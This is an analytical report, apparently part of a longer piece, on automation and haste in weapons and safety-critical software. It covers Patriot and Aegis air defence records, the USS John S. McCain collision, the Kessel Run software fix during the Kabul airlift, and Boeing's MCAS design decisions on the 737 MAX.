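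In 2017 a fourth test led DOT&E to the same verdict on training. The office was still asking the Army to check the simulations it relied on by flying a test against a target imitating an anti-radiation missile, and to try Patriot in large exercises with many kinds of aircraft. Both requests closely match the conditions in which the Tornado was lost 14 years earlier. The software the Army was about to field included changes meant to improve identification, support Mode 5 and reduce false tracks. In 2018 DOT&E rated it as good as its predecessor or better. The office also noted "long-standing shortfalls in reliability and training" and new problems in how people and machine worked together.

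Schedule pressure played some part in this. Patriot's managers planned to replace its radar, which broke down too often, but not until after a major operational test. DOT&E said that the schedule was forcing the system into the test before the fix was ready, that there was no money for the fix, and that managers had accepted the risk. The problem was breakdowns rather than misidentification, but it shows that managers of a decades-old programme can still put meeting a date ahead of fixing a known fault.

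The Defense Science Board criticised the lack of a shared air picture in 2005, and this has been the slowest problem to fix. The Army's solution is the Integrated Battle Command System, a network meant to combine data from many sensors and pass it to the units that fire. The Army was still running operational flight tests of the system in October 2025, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*. A new radar for Patriot's interceptors is supposed to feed into the same network, and DOT&E reported plans for more operational testing of the radar in fiscal 2026.

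When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force still had to approve any Patriot shot. The batteries had lost their freedom to fire because of two shootings in eleven days in 2003, and 14 years of partial repairs had not restored it. Similar mistakes were still turning up in operational tests, so the Air Force had a reason to keep control. The harm done by this restriction is difficult to judge, because it would be dangerous under missile attack but matters little when nobody is attacking, and commanders can loosen it if a threat appears.

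## Air defences that succeeded at high levels of automation

In 2003 Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi missiles in a month. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, the United Arab Emirates detected 137 ballistic missiles. Binnie (2026) reported in *Iran conflict 2026* that, according to the country's defence ministry, its crews had intercepted all but five, which fell into the sea. Governments have an obvious motive to overstate such figures, and the first claims about Patriot in 1991 were badly wrong. But if this one is even roughly right, it is very strong evidence for relying on automation, because people could not have handled an attack of that size one missile at a time.

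### Twenty missiles in 90 seconds

Suppose that 20 ballistic missiles approach one battery together and the crew has 90 seconds in which to engage them. An operator who takes 15 seconds to check and approve each shot will get through six:

90 ÷ 15 = 6

Nobody will fire at the other 14 before they arrive. If she shortens the check to five seconds, she can cover 18, but she will have time to do little more than read the computer's label and press a button. Her approval would then add delay and almost no judgement.

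More operators would help only somewhat, since they would have to avoid firing at the same missile and agree on which ones matter. David Shank, a retired colonel who commanded a Patriot battalion, explains in TWZ's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran's Barrages* (2026) that American crews let a missile fall if it is heading for empty desert. A computer can work out where 20 missiles will land, and which launcher should fire at each one, far faster than a crew can.

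Hawley, the Army psychologist who warned against automatic mode in 1992, thinks defending against even a single ballistic missile requires more automation than Patriot's semi-automatic mode provides. He therefore accepts that near-autonomous operation is sometimes necessary, but he is much less sure that the person monitoring it can be a dependable safeguard. In his view, today's systems occupy a "dangerous middle ground" in which people still occasionally need to intervene but are bad at doing so.

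People can still exercise judgement before an attack by deciding what the computer may shoot at and where. The Navy and the Army did this quite differently.

### How the Navy and the Army set up their systems

The crew of an Aegis ship can automate parts of the job separately by switching on sets of rules that the Navy calls doctrines. Kahn and colleagues list the main ones. One sends an IFF query to everything in a chosen area. Another labels each track friend, unknown or hostile from its position, speed, course and IFF reply, and a third deletes tracks that look like clutter. The crew can also have Aegis pick out threats and alert a person, who does the firing. Or they can switch on a doctrine called Auto-Special, and the ship will fire by itself at anything within set limits unless someone stops it. In principle, a captain can let the computer fire at the fastest incoming missiles and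 have people make every other shot.

Patriot's automatic mode also fires only at targets that meet set criteria, and Kahn and colleagues consider it very similar to the Navy's system. They attribute the difference in outcomes mainly to the organisations. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. The Navy expected several qualified sailors to work on identifying a track, even with the automation on, and warned them in its manuals that the equipment might be wrong. Hawley places more blame on the design, because Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing.

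Kahn and colleagues also write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. Hawley says Patriot was in automatic mode in both shootings. If Kahn and colleagues are right about even one of them, a crew that trusts the screen can defeat the purpose of the safer semi-automatic mode, and the Army's attitude did more harm than its choice of mode.

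The record doesn't strongly support the conclusion that the Navy's way is safer. The crew of the Vincennes were trained to rely on their own judgement, and they misread correct information from their computer. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024. Navy crews aren't always more experienced, either. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), a former destroyer captain says it was "a miracle" to keep the same team together from basic training to deployment. The Navy does seem to have the better arrangement for automatic fire, because its crews can limit it to the targets that need it.

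### The Red Sea since 2023

The Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in October 2023. Over the next 15 months the US Navy engaged more than 400 of their drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles, according to TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*. Its surface ships fired about 220 air-defence missiles and 160 shells. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who headed the surface fleet, said they fired about two rounds for each incoming missile.

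The count of 400 includes targets that aircraft dealt with, so it doesn't measure Aegis's performance alone. It also depends on what the Navy counts as an engagement. Navy officials told Janes that one carrier group had 770 engagements in nine months, but that figure included "non-kinetic" ones, presumably jamming and similar measures. A better sign of success is that the Houthis had not hit any American warships by January 2025. They had more success against merchant ships, which had no such defences of their own. Newsday reported, while the campaign was still under way, that the Houthis had targeted more than 90 merchant ships, sunk two and killed four sailors.

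It is unclear how much of this the ships did automatically. The destroyer USS Carney engaged Houthi weapons 51 times. Its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, said the crew had nine to 20 seconds to detect a ballistic missile, decide whether it was inbound and within reach, and get everyone off the deck, according to *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024). He stressed that he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers as well as in the equipment. It seems the crew still made decisions, while the machine did nearly everything else.

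On 30 January 2024, the Phalanx gun on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within a nautical mile of the ship, a defence official confirmed in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). At the speed of the Exocets that hit the Stark, the missile would have been about seven seconds away. A person could have approved the shot only if they were sitting ready at the console, so the gun was probably in automatic mode, though nobody has said so publicly.

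The Phalanx gun succeeded only after the defences that should have stopped the missile first had failed. In earlier attacks, destroyers had stopped such missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. The official declined to say why this one got through. CENTCOM (2024), the American command for the Middle East, reported that the Gravely had shot the missile down but did not mention the Phalanx or the distance.

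Missiles were easier to identify than drones. A serving officer told Ziezulewicz that anything coming out of Yemen at a missile's speed is plainly a missile, while drones "just act like airplanes". If a drone and a friendly jet were on similar bearings, the radar or the crew could swap their tracks, much as a reused track number may have misled the crew of the Vincennes. The former destroyer captain also described long streaks of radar clutter that looked like something racing at the ship and then vanished. He thought the Navy had been lucky, and warned that crews deleted these streaks so routinely that they might one day delete a missile.

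### Patriot and Iron Dome against Iran

American Patriot crews faced their first large test since 2003 in June 2025, when Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar (Altman 2025, *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History*). General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the oldest American soldier involved was 28 and the youngest had served for less than two years (256 Today, *Defending Iranian missile attack 'largest single Patriot engagement in US military history'*). Hawley has long argued that Patriot needs experienced operators. Al Udeid suggests that young crews can do well when the targets really are ballistic missiles, but it hardly tested the skill he worries about most, noticing when the computer is wrong.

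The 2026 war was far bigger. By 3 March, Gulf defence ministries had released the following figures, which Reuters (2026) collected.

| Country | Ballistic missiles detected | Intercepted | Drones detected | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 186 | 172 | 812 | 755 |
| Qatar | 101 | 98 | 39 | 24 |
| Kuwait | 178 | 178 | not listed here | not listed here |

Bahrain reported only the number it had destroyed, 73 missiles and 91 drones. By 7 March the UAE's count had risen to 190 of 205 ballistic missiles destroyed, according to The National (2026). *The Eroding Shield* (2026), by JINSA, an American think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, puts the overall interception rate for American, Israeli and Arab defences above 90 per cent.

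The UAE's defenders stopped 172 of 186 missiles, or 92 per cent. Of the other 14, 13 fell into the sea and one landed on UAE territory. If those 13 were never going to hit anything, the defenders stopped 172 of the 173 that threatened the country. But some of the 172 might have failed even if nobody had fired at them. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* estimates that about half of Iran's missiles failed by themselves in its first direct attack on Israel in 2024, and about a tenth in the second. It is better to report such failures separately, as the American command CENTCOM did in *U.S., Partner Forces Defend Against Aggressive Iranian Behavior* (2026). It said that of five missiles fired on 2 June, two aimed at Kuwait fell short or broke up and three aimed at Bahrain were shot down.

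Not all of the credit belongs to Patriot either, because the UAE also operates two other missile defences, the American THAAD and the South Korean M-SAM II, as Binnie noted later in March. After about ten days the UAE published less detail, possibly to keep useful information from Iran, according to Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026). Barton (2026) reported in *Iran conflict 2026* that by the end of March the UAE's running total was 433 ballistic missiles and 1,977 drones "engaged", which does not necessarily mean they were hit.

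TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1400 Iranian Missiles And Drones In Epic Fury* gives the US Army's own total. General John Rafferty, who heads the Army's missile defence command, counted 125 ballistic missiles in the June 2025 war and over 1,200 missiles and drones in 2026. Mavraganis (2026) points out in *«Η μεγαλύτερη μάχη αεράμυνας στην ιστορία μας»* that these figures leave out the Navy, the Air Force and allies. None of the tallies includes friendly losses, although friendly fire occurred in Kuwait during the war.

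It is also unclear how often Patriot fired on its own. Shank says a person ultimately directs a unit to engage a particular target, but he doesn't say whether that person approves each shot or clears a whole group at once.

Park concludes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that interception rates were high but imperfect, and that some attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases without reducing what American and allied forces could do. By August this defence had used about 1,500 US Patriot interceptors, or 65 per cent of the country's stock, according to AP's *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says* (2026). With so few left, every shot at a false track now wastes a scarce interceptor as well as the three to five million dollars Shank gives as its price.

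Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, is harder to judge. Israel's military said that its interception rate against Iran in 2025 began at 90 to 95 per cent and came to about 86 per cent overall, according to Newser's *Iran Got Better at Outsmarting Israel's Missile Shield*. But that figure covers Iron Dome and five other systems, most of which are meant to stop much larger missiles, so it is almost no help in judging Iron Dome alone.

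The evidence from Ukraine is even more limited. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in March 2026 that Gulf states had fired 800 Patriot interceptors in three days, more than the 600 Ukraine had used in four years of war. *$6m fireworks* (2026) recounts that officials later admitted the numbers covered only certain advanced types. A blog post by ktemoc (2026) cites the Ukrainian air force's communications chief as confirming that Russian ballistic missiles were getting harder to stop. This does not establish how often Patriot hit those missiles, in which mode it was operating, or whether it ever hit a friendly aircraft.

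### From 96 per cent to 9

Sceptics of all these figures can point to the claims made for Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War. On 15 February, before the war ended, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot missile factory that the system had destroyed 41 of the 42 Scuds it engaged. After the war, officials gave Congress a figure of 96 per cent, then lowered it to 80 and later to 70, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Israel's military, congressional researchers and analysts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology all concluded that Patriot had hit few Scuds, if any.

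GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the strongest evidence supported Patriot hits on only about four of the roughly 45 warheads engaged, or 9 per cent, according to a Carnegie Endowment review (1999). This figure is the share of engagements with good proof of a hit, though people often quote it as Patriot's success rate. The other 91 per cent includes clear misses and cases that nobody could settle. The batteries lacked data recorders, which made those cases harder to settle. Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, which confused the interceptors and must have made it hard for observers to tell a hit from a missile breaking up by itself.

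Winslow Wheeler, a long-time critic of Pentagon spending, argues in a Responsible Statecraft column that the same thing is happening again (available in Russian translation as *"Чудо-оружие" оказалось пустышкой*, 2026). He cites a preliminary analysis by Theodore Postol, whose doubts about the 1991 claims proved justified, that puts Patriot's success rate against Iranian ballistic missiles at under 5 per cent. He also cites a Pentagon inspector general's finding that Iranian strikes destroyed hundreds of American and allied facilities, at a cost of four to nine billion dollars.

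Postol's estimate is difficult to reconcile with what happened in the UAE. If the country's defences had stopped only 5 per cent of the first 186 missiles, or nine, and half of the remaining 177 had failed unaided, nearly 90 would still have landed roughly where Iran aimed them. The government admitted to one on its territory. Ministries do hide damage, but dozens of ballistic missile strikes would be very hard to hide. Postol could still be right about Patriot if THAAD and the Korean system made nearly all the interceptions, which seems unlikely. The ministry's claim of 178 out of 178 is about as trustworthy as Bush's claim of 41 out of 42, but the true rate is probably high.

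An independent review could settle much of the uncertainty about how well Patriot and THAAD performed. According to Wheeler, GAO confirmed that it had not assessed their performance and was instead examining the plans for replacing the missiles.

### Old systems, quickly corrected

The best of these results came in a narrow task, stopping ballistic missiles and fast cruise missiles, which behave like nothing else in the sky. *Exquisite Defense Fails in Practice*, from the watchdog group POGO, treats this narrowness as a weakness, and it is one when an enemy attacks with something else. Qatar reported stopping 97 per cent of ballistic missiles but only 24 of 39 drones.

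A lack of friendly aircraft near the targets can explain only part of the good record, because carriers were launching jets in the Red Sea and many friendly aircraft were flying over the Gulf during the 2026 war. The biggest change since 2003 was the increase in real missiles, which made any one missile warning much more likely to be correct.

All three American systems had also been in service since the early 1980s, and each had failed badly in that time. JINSA credits the interceptions of 2026 to years of preparation. Shank says the Army had rehearsed the defence of Israel and the Gulf for decades, with Patriot battalions rotating through the region since the 2000s. A new model put into soldiers' hands within 30 days would have no comparable history of use or preparation.

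Yet the Red Sea crews also benefited from speed. Admiral James Kilby, the Navy's second-ranking officer, recalled that as a young officer he mailed Aegis data tapes ashore and waited months for the analysis. McLane said the analysis took about 40 days after the first Red Sea engagement and 48 hours by January 2025. The Navy used the results to correct software and to update a "Red Sea Syllabus" for ships about to deploy. Fabey's *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations* reports that the Carney's captain praised the technicians ashore who helped his crew adapt Aegis. This quick feedback is very close to what Hegseth wants. Hawley, who opposes haste, also writes that the first users of an automated system must expect a period of debugging and often have to work out for themselves how best to use it.

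Iron Dome is the strongest evidence that a system need not be old to be trusted. Israel chose the design in 2007 and first shot down a rocket with it in 2011, which is fast for a weapon of this kind. But its designers could concentrate on one sort of target, and frequent attacks soon showed whether it worked.

These successes mostly support quickly correcting systems whose faults people already know. They give much less support to quickly fielding a new system for a broad task, where a crew may not be able to tell whether a good result was luck. They do not support moving slowly either. Israel's interception rate fell in 2025 after Iran switched to smaller daytime waves, launched from more places and at irregular intervals. Long experience with the old pattern of attack would not have been enough to restore the rate.

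## USS John S. McCain and the Kabul airlift: whether haste or slow procurement is to blame

Aegis crews in the Red Sea benefited from quick software fixes. The crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain had waited months for help with a steering system that kept giving false alarms. They were taking the ship to Singapore, where programmers were due to examine it, when it collided with an oil tanker on 21 August 2017, killing ten sailors. Four years later, during the evacuation of Kabul, Air Force programmers repaired a failing flight-planning program in about half a day.

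In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines both episodes and argues that military software causes accidents largely because contractors develop it slowly and rigidly and give its users little say. If he is right, critics who blame haste have the cause nearly backwards, and the quick feedback Hegseth wants should prevent accidents.

### Touch screens on the bridge

The Navy announced its first contract for the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System in July 2008, with the defence company Northrop Grumman. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, write that the system was meant to save money. It put the ship's throttles on touch screens and let as few as three sailors navigate from a bridge that had sometimes held a dozen or more. The first destroyer sailed with it in 2011. In 2016 the McCain became the first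 ship to receive it in the Seventh Fleet, a western Pacific force that was constantly responding to crises.

The new system soon developed faults, which technicians who came aboard in January 2017 could not reproduce. In August alone, it issued 63 alerts, most of them about steering. The Navy was short of staff and had waived the requirement that the ship carry a technician trained on the system, so the crew usually responded to faults by restarting it.

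The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, lost faith in the automation and often switched some of it off by running the system in backup manual mode. Two other captains agreed with him that the automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. But Sanchez did not realise that backup mode also removed a safeguard. Normally, sailors at both stations had to press buttons before steering passed from one to the other. In backup mode, a station could take the steering without anyone's agreement. This was meant to let sailors elsewhere steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

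This is the bypassing that Kane and Chaudhry predict. The McCain is better evidence for it than the muted alarm on the Stark, because the McCain's officers had listed the system as a major problem by March, months before the collision gave anyone a reason to make excuses. But by avoiding the unreliable part of the system, Sanchez put his crew in a mode whose dangers they understood even less.

### Three minutes and 19 seconds

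Shortly before 5:21 a.m., in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, Sanchez saw that his helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was struggling to handle both steering and speed. Bordeaux had joined the Navy in February and had steered the ship alone only six times. Sanchez told him to keep steering and had the crew move speed control to Dontrius Mitchell at the next console, the lee helm.

During the change, the steering went to Mitchell's console too. Bordeaux, Mitchell and a third sailor there all denied touching anything that could have transferred it, but investigators found no malfunction in the system's logs and concluded that somebody had pressed the wrong button. Each screen displayed the station in control in a box of green text only slightly larger than the type in an ordinary letter, and neither Bordeaux nor Mitchell noticed. Bordeaux turned the wheel, the ship did not respond, and at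 5:20:39 he called out that he had lost steering.

A second mistake, in controlling the McCain's two propeller shafts, turned the ship. The crew normally kept the shafts' controls linked, or "ganged", so that changing the speed of one changed the other. The sailors had to transfer the shafts to Mitchell one at a time, and the link broke. Mitchell remembered ticking the box that restored it, but according to the logs the shafts stayed separate. When an officer ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, Mitchell slowed only the left propeller. The right one kept driving at about 20 knots and pushed the ship more than 45 degrees to the left in 79 seconds. Sanchez saw on an instrument that the rudders were pointing straight ahead and could not work out why his ship was turning.

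The officers then tried to steer from a station at the stern. That station and the bridge each had a large red button that took control of the steering, but many of the crew believed that the one on the bridge sent control to the stern. Sailors in both places pressed their buttons, and control switched three times in less than half a minute. At some point during this, the rudders swung briefly to the left, which tightened the turn. The tanker, the Alnic MC, hit the destroyer at 5:23:58. According to Singapore's Ministry of Transport, the tanker's bridge team had seen the destroyer turning but presumed that it would pass safely ahead.

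### Blaming the crew, changing the throttles

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to too little training and inadequate procedures. The use of backup mode and the crew's failure to warn nearby ships contributed. The NTSB also found that the design of the touch screens had made the crew's errors more likely, and that the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to move control between stations.

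The Navy was harder on the crew. Its *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* called the collision avoidable. Prosecutors charged Sanchez with homicide but dropped the charge, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. So did the chief petty officer responsible for training, who had received at most an hour of instruction on the system. Yet a separate Navy review acknowledged "known vulnerabilities" in how the system shifted steering and thrust. The Navy also ordered every destroyer with the system to divide steering and speed between two sailors, as Sanchez had done. His order seems to have been sound in itself, although the NTSB faulted him for changing the controls so close to other ships. Miller and colleagues found no sign that anyone who developed or deployed the system faced consequences.

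It is difficult to say how much the software was to blame. Two months earlier, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald, from the same fleet, had collided with a merchant ship, killing seven sailors, and the Fitzgerald did not have the new system. Thin training and exhausted crews could evidently cause a fatal collision without it. But the McCain's accident, in which steering was at the wrong console and one propeller overpowered the other, depended heavily on the system's design.

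When Navy engineers later surveyed destroyer crews, the most common request was for the old throttles. In USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019), Rear Admiral Bill Galinis calls the touch-screen controls "overly complex" and explains that shipbuilders had a lot of influence over bridge design because no Navy specification covered it. The Navy decided to add physical throttles alongside the screens on new destroyers and 32 existing ones, starting in the summer of 2020. According to the NTSB's report, as quoted by the military news site Task & Purpose, physical throttles make it easier to tell whether the propellers are turning at the same speed. Seeing two levers out of line might well have alerted Mitchell that they were not.

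The collision put the ship out of action for about two years. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* puts the damage at over $100 million, and the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* puts it at over $223 million. This was probably a greater military loss than the two aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003, and it happened in peacetime.

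### Why slow development might cause accidents

Ding looks at what officials and contractors decide the software must do, years before an accident, whereas accident inquiries usually concentrate on the last few minutes and the people in the room. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that mattered for safety were made at the concept stage. Under waterfall development, operators see the product only after those decisions, and Ding describes three ways this leads to accidents.

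One is a confusing interface. Software can meet every written requirement and still be dangerous to use. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface anyway.

Developers may also fail to discover a hazard because they do not know how crews work, as with the Patriot computer at Dhahran that soldiers left running for days. Finally, they may know about a fault but find it too late or too expensive to redesign the system. For example, in 2014 Navy officials found that one component of the McCain's navigation system malfunctioned if it tracked more than 150 ships at once, and they told sailors to delete some of the ships from tracking.

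Ding thinks bureaucratic habit and the interests of large contractors keep the waterfall method in use. He accepts it for hardware, where engineers can predict most of the ways a part will break. More of the danger in software comes from how people use it, which is hard to predict without involving them.

Much of the McCain case fits this argument. The Navy modernised the system without consulting its own human-factors specialists, and learned only after ten deaths how much its sailors disliked the throttles. The crew had also reported faults for months without a lasting repair, which is the best argument in this case for feedback within days.

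But Northrop Grumman kept improving the system after 2008, so the controls on one ship might not match those on another. The manual aboard the McCain was three years out of date. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* adds that the documentation did not mention the button for linking the shafts. Some of the danger therefore came from changes that the Navy's manuals and training did not keep up with. A department that installs new AI models within 30 days of their release would face this problem far more often.

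### Half a day in Kabul

The Air Force planned the Kabul airlift from an operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar. It had started trying to modernise the software for such centres in 2006, beginning with a list of requirements. By late 2016 the programme was three years behind schedule, its estimated development cost had doubled to $745 million, and no code had reached users. Colonel Brian Beachkofski gives this account in *Making the Kessel Run* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2022). He commanded Kessel Run, the Air Force software unit that took over the work after the programme was cancelled in 2017.

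Slow procurement more often leaves users without new software than it causes a collision. In April 2026 the Pentagon cancelled new control software for GPS satellites because the programme could not deliver what was needed in time and at acceptable risk, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026). Planners at Al Udeid had also gone without new software, scheduling aerial refuelling with magnets on a whiteboard.

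Kessel Run's programmers sat with these planners, gave them incomplete but working software and improved it while the planners used it. One of its programs, Slapshot, scheduled flights and was built for ordinary traffic. Then Kabul fell, and the number of missions rose tenfold within days. Everstine (2021) reports in *What can Kabul teach the military about evacuation missions?* that the military had expected to fly out 5,000 to 9,000 people a day but moved about 21,000 at the peak. According to Beachkofski, Slapshot stopped loading on 24 August.

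| Time in Boston | Events |
|---|---|
| 02:49 | A liaison officer in Qatar reports the fault to Kessel Run. |
| 04:03 | The outage team starts work. |
| 07:09 | The programmers join the call and confirm the cause. |
| 08:28 | The applications crash completely. |
| 09:07 | The team has doubled Slapshot's computing capacity. |
| 10:25 | The programmers add a feature that displays missions in smaller groups. |
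| 16:06 | Users in Qatar confirm that Slapshot works. |

The usual figure of 12 hours for the repair is counted from 04:03, but the planners waited a little over 13 hours. In *Kessel Run's SlapShot saves lives* (Coleman), an engineer recalls that pages took three to six minutes to load before the repair and about three seconds afterwards. The programmers first tested their changes on a separate copy of the system, while liaison officers checked with users what they needed. By Ding's count, the military planned and directed 2,627 flights over the whole operation.

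The automation failed in Kabul, and its users did nothing wrong. Kessel Run knew about the fault and had planned to upgrade Slapshot to handle more than five times the normal load, but had postponed the work until the following summer in favour of other tasks. Haste played a part, since the Air Force was using unfinished software with a known limit. The failure disrupted planning for some hours at a very bad time, but the airlift continued.

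The Kabul software was fielded quickly but not prematurely, because its makers understood this weakness and its users could contact them. The Navy took eight years from a first contract to install its navigation system on the McCain, and still gave it to a crew who did not know how to transfer control safely.

### How far one success goes

The Kabul airlift complicates Ding's explanation of why known faults go unfixed. Kessel Run worked in short cycles and in close contact with its users, yet it still postponed a repair until the fault caused problems. Its advantage was that it could make the repair in a day once it became urgent.

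Slapshot probably gets too much credit for the airlift. Ding quotes the general in charge praising Kessel Run's software as "a reliable, adaptable tool", but his source is the U.S. Air Force's *Kessel Run's C2IMERA used during Afghan evacuation*, which is about a different program that monitors air bases. According to Task & Purpose, airmen at Kabul airport collected flight details in a shared Google Doc. The U.S. Air Force's *One year later, historic Afghan airlift inspires pride and reflection* reports that 778 aircraft passed through that airport, so many of the 2,627 flights were presumably refuelling missions or flights between other places. The two fullest accounts of the repair come from Kessel Run's commander and its public affairs office.

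Independent testers have not confirmed that the software works well in general. *Air Operations Center*, by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), reports that as of 2024 nobody had run a dedicated operational test of the new suite that includes Kessel Run's tools, and that the data were insufficient to judge its effectiveness. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center* reports that the older system was still the fielded version in February 2026, although parts of the new suite had begun to reach operations centres. Short cycles produced useful programs quickly, but in nine years they had not replaced the whole system.

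Ding concedes that his one success comes from a single mission. His choice of accidents is also a problem, because most military software of the period came from waterfall programmes, so most accidents involving it would trace back to one whether or not the method was to blame. Patriot and Aegis came from such programmes too, and both later performed well against real missiles. Ding tries to address this by looking in each case for hazards that early contact with users would have exposed. This works fairly well for the McCain's throttles, but he would need a much larger sample of both kinds of project to show that iterative ones have fewer accidents.

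### What user feedback can catch

Ding's cases still weaken the simplest argument against speed, because the Vincennes, Patriot and McCain cases all involved systems that took many years to develop. In its January strategy, the Department of War calls for "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement", which fairly describes Kessel Run. But Kessel Run also tested its fixes before releasing them, while the strategy lists testing among the blockers. The testing office, DOT&E, seems to see no conflict between speed and testing. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes collecting data from the early use of unfinished products, when faults are cheaper to fix.

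Feedback within days works best when a fault is obvious and survivable. Every planner could see that Slapshot wasn't loading. If it had produced a bad schedule instead, Ding suggests, an aircraft might have taken off without a tanker to refuel it and had to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. That would be serious, but much less so than firing at a friendly aircraft. He doubts that a method without detailed written requirements is suitable for nuclear command and control, where the first serious failure could be catastrophic.

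Air defence is somewhere in between. Patriot fired on friendly aircraft so rarely that a few days of use would almost certainly not have revealed that error. But its false missile tracks were common and mostly harmless. A team that collected daily reports of them, and had the authority to change the software or restrict its use, might have acted before Patriot shot down the Tornado.

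## The Boeing 737 MAX: a civilian product rushed by competition

The armed forces in the earlier cases mostly had many years to find their systems' faults, but Boeing designed the 737 MAX, a short-haul airliner, in a race with Airbus. Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people aboard. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing's internal records link several decisions behind this to schedule and cost, so the case is much better evidence about haste than any of the military accidents.

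Many of those records appear in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff were plainly angry with Boeing, but they cite the company's emails and engineering documents in detail.

### The race with Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with new engines that promised up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees the next month that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. He preferred to build a new aircraft towards the end of the decade. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August 2011 Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines.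 One industry analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, against $10 billion for a new design.

This decision was not reckless in itself. Airbus had made the same choice, and more than five years passed before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, certified the MAX in March 2017. Competition did more harm by leading Boeing to promise customers that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

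The programme's chief engineer told the House committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". Managers rejected a backup speed indicator partly because it might have put that objective at risk. They also kept a countdown clock in their conference room and cut 2,000 work hours from retesting the aircraft's electronics. When some foreign airlines asked for simulator training in 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot talked one of them out of it. He had earlier written of a possible training requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." A jury later acquitted him of fraud. The FAA approved a computer course that it thought pilots could finish in about two hours.

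### How MCAS worked

The new engines were larger and the 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was already high, a position in which the wings can lose lift and stall. To make the MAX behave like its predecessor, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It worked like this:

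1. A vane on the side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
2. If the angle was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. It stopped when the stabiliser had moved a set distance, or when the pilot countered it with switches on the control column.
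4. If the vane still reported a high angle about five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again.

The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that vane failed and reported a high angle, MCAS would keep pushing a normally flying aircraft towards the ground.

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. Flight tests showed that the MAX also needed help near a stall at low speed, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. In March 2016, a year before certification, two senior managers approved a version that worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed. One of the two managers, the chief engineer, later said he had not known that MCAS used a single vane or could activate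 repeatedly.

He also had not known about a November 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS activating by mistake, a result the pilot judged "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing engineers recorded the ten-second result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

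Some of Boeing's staff asked the right questions about MCAS. In 2015 an authorised representative, an employee whom the FAA allows to check designs on its behalf, asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single vane. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

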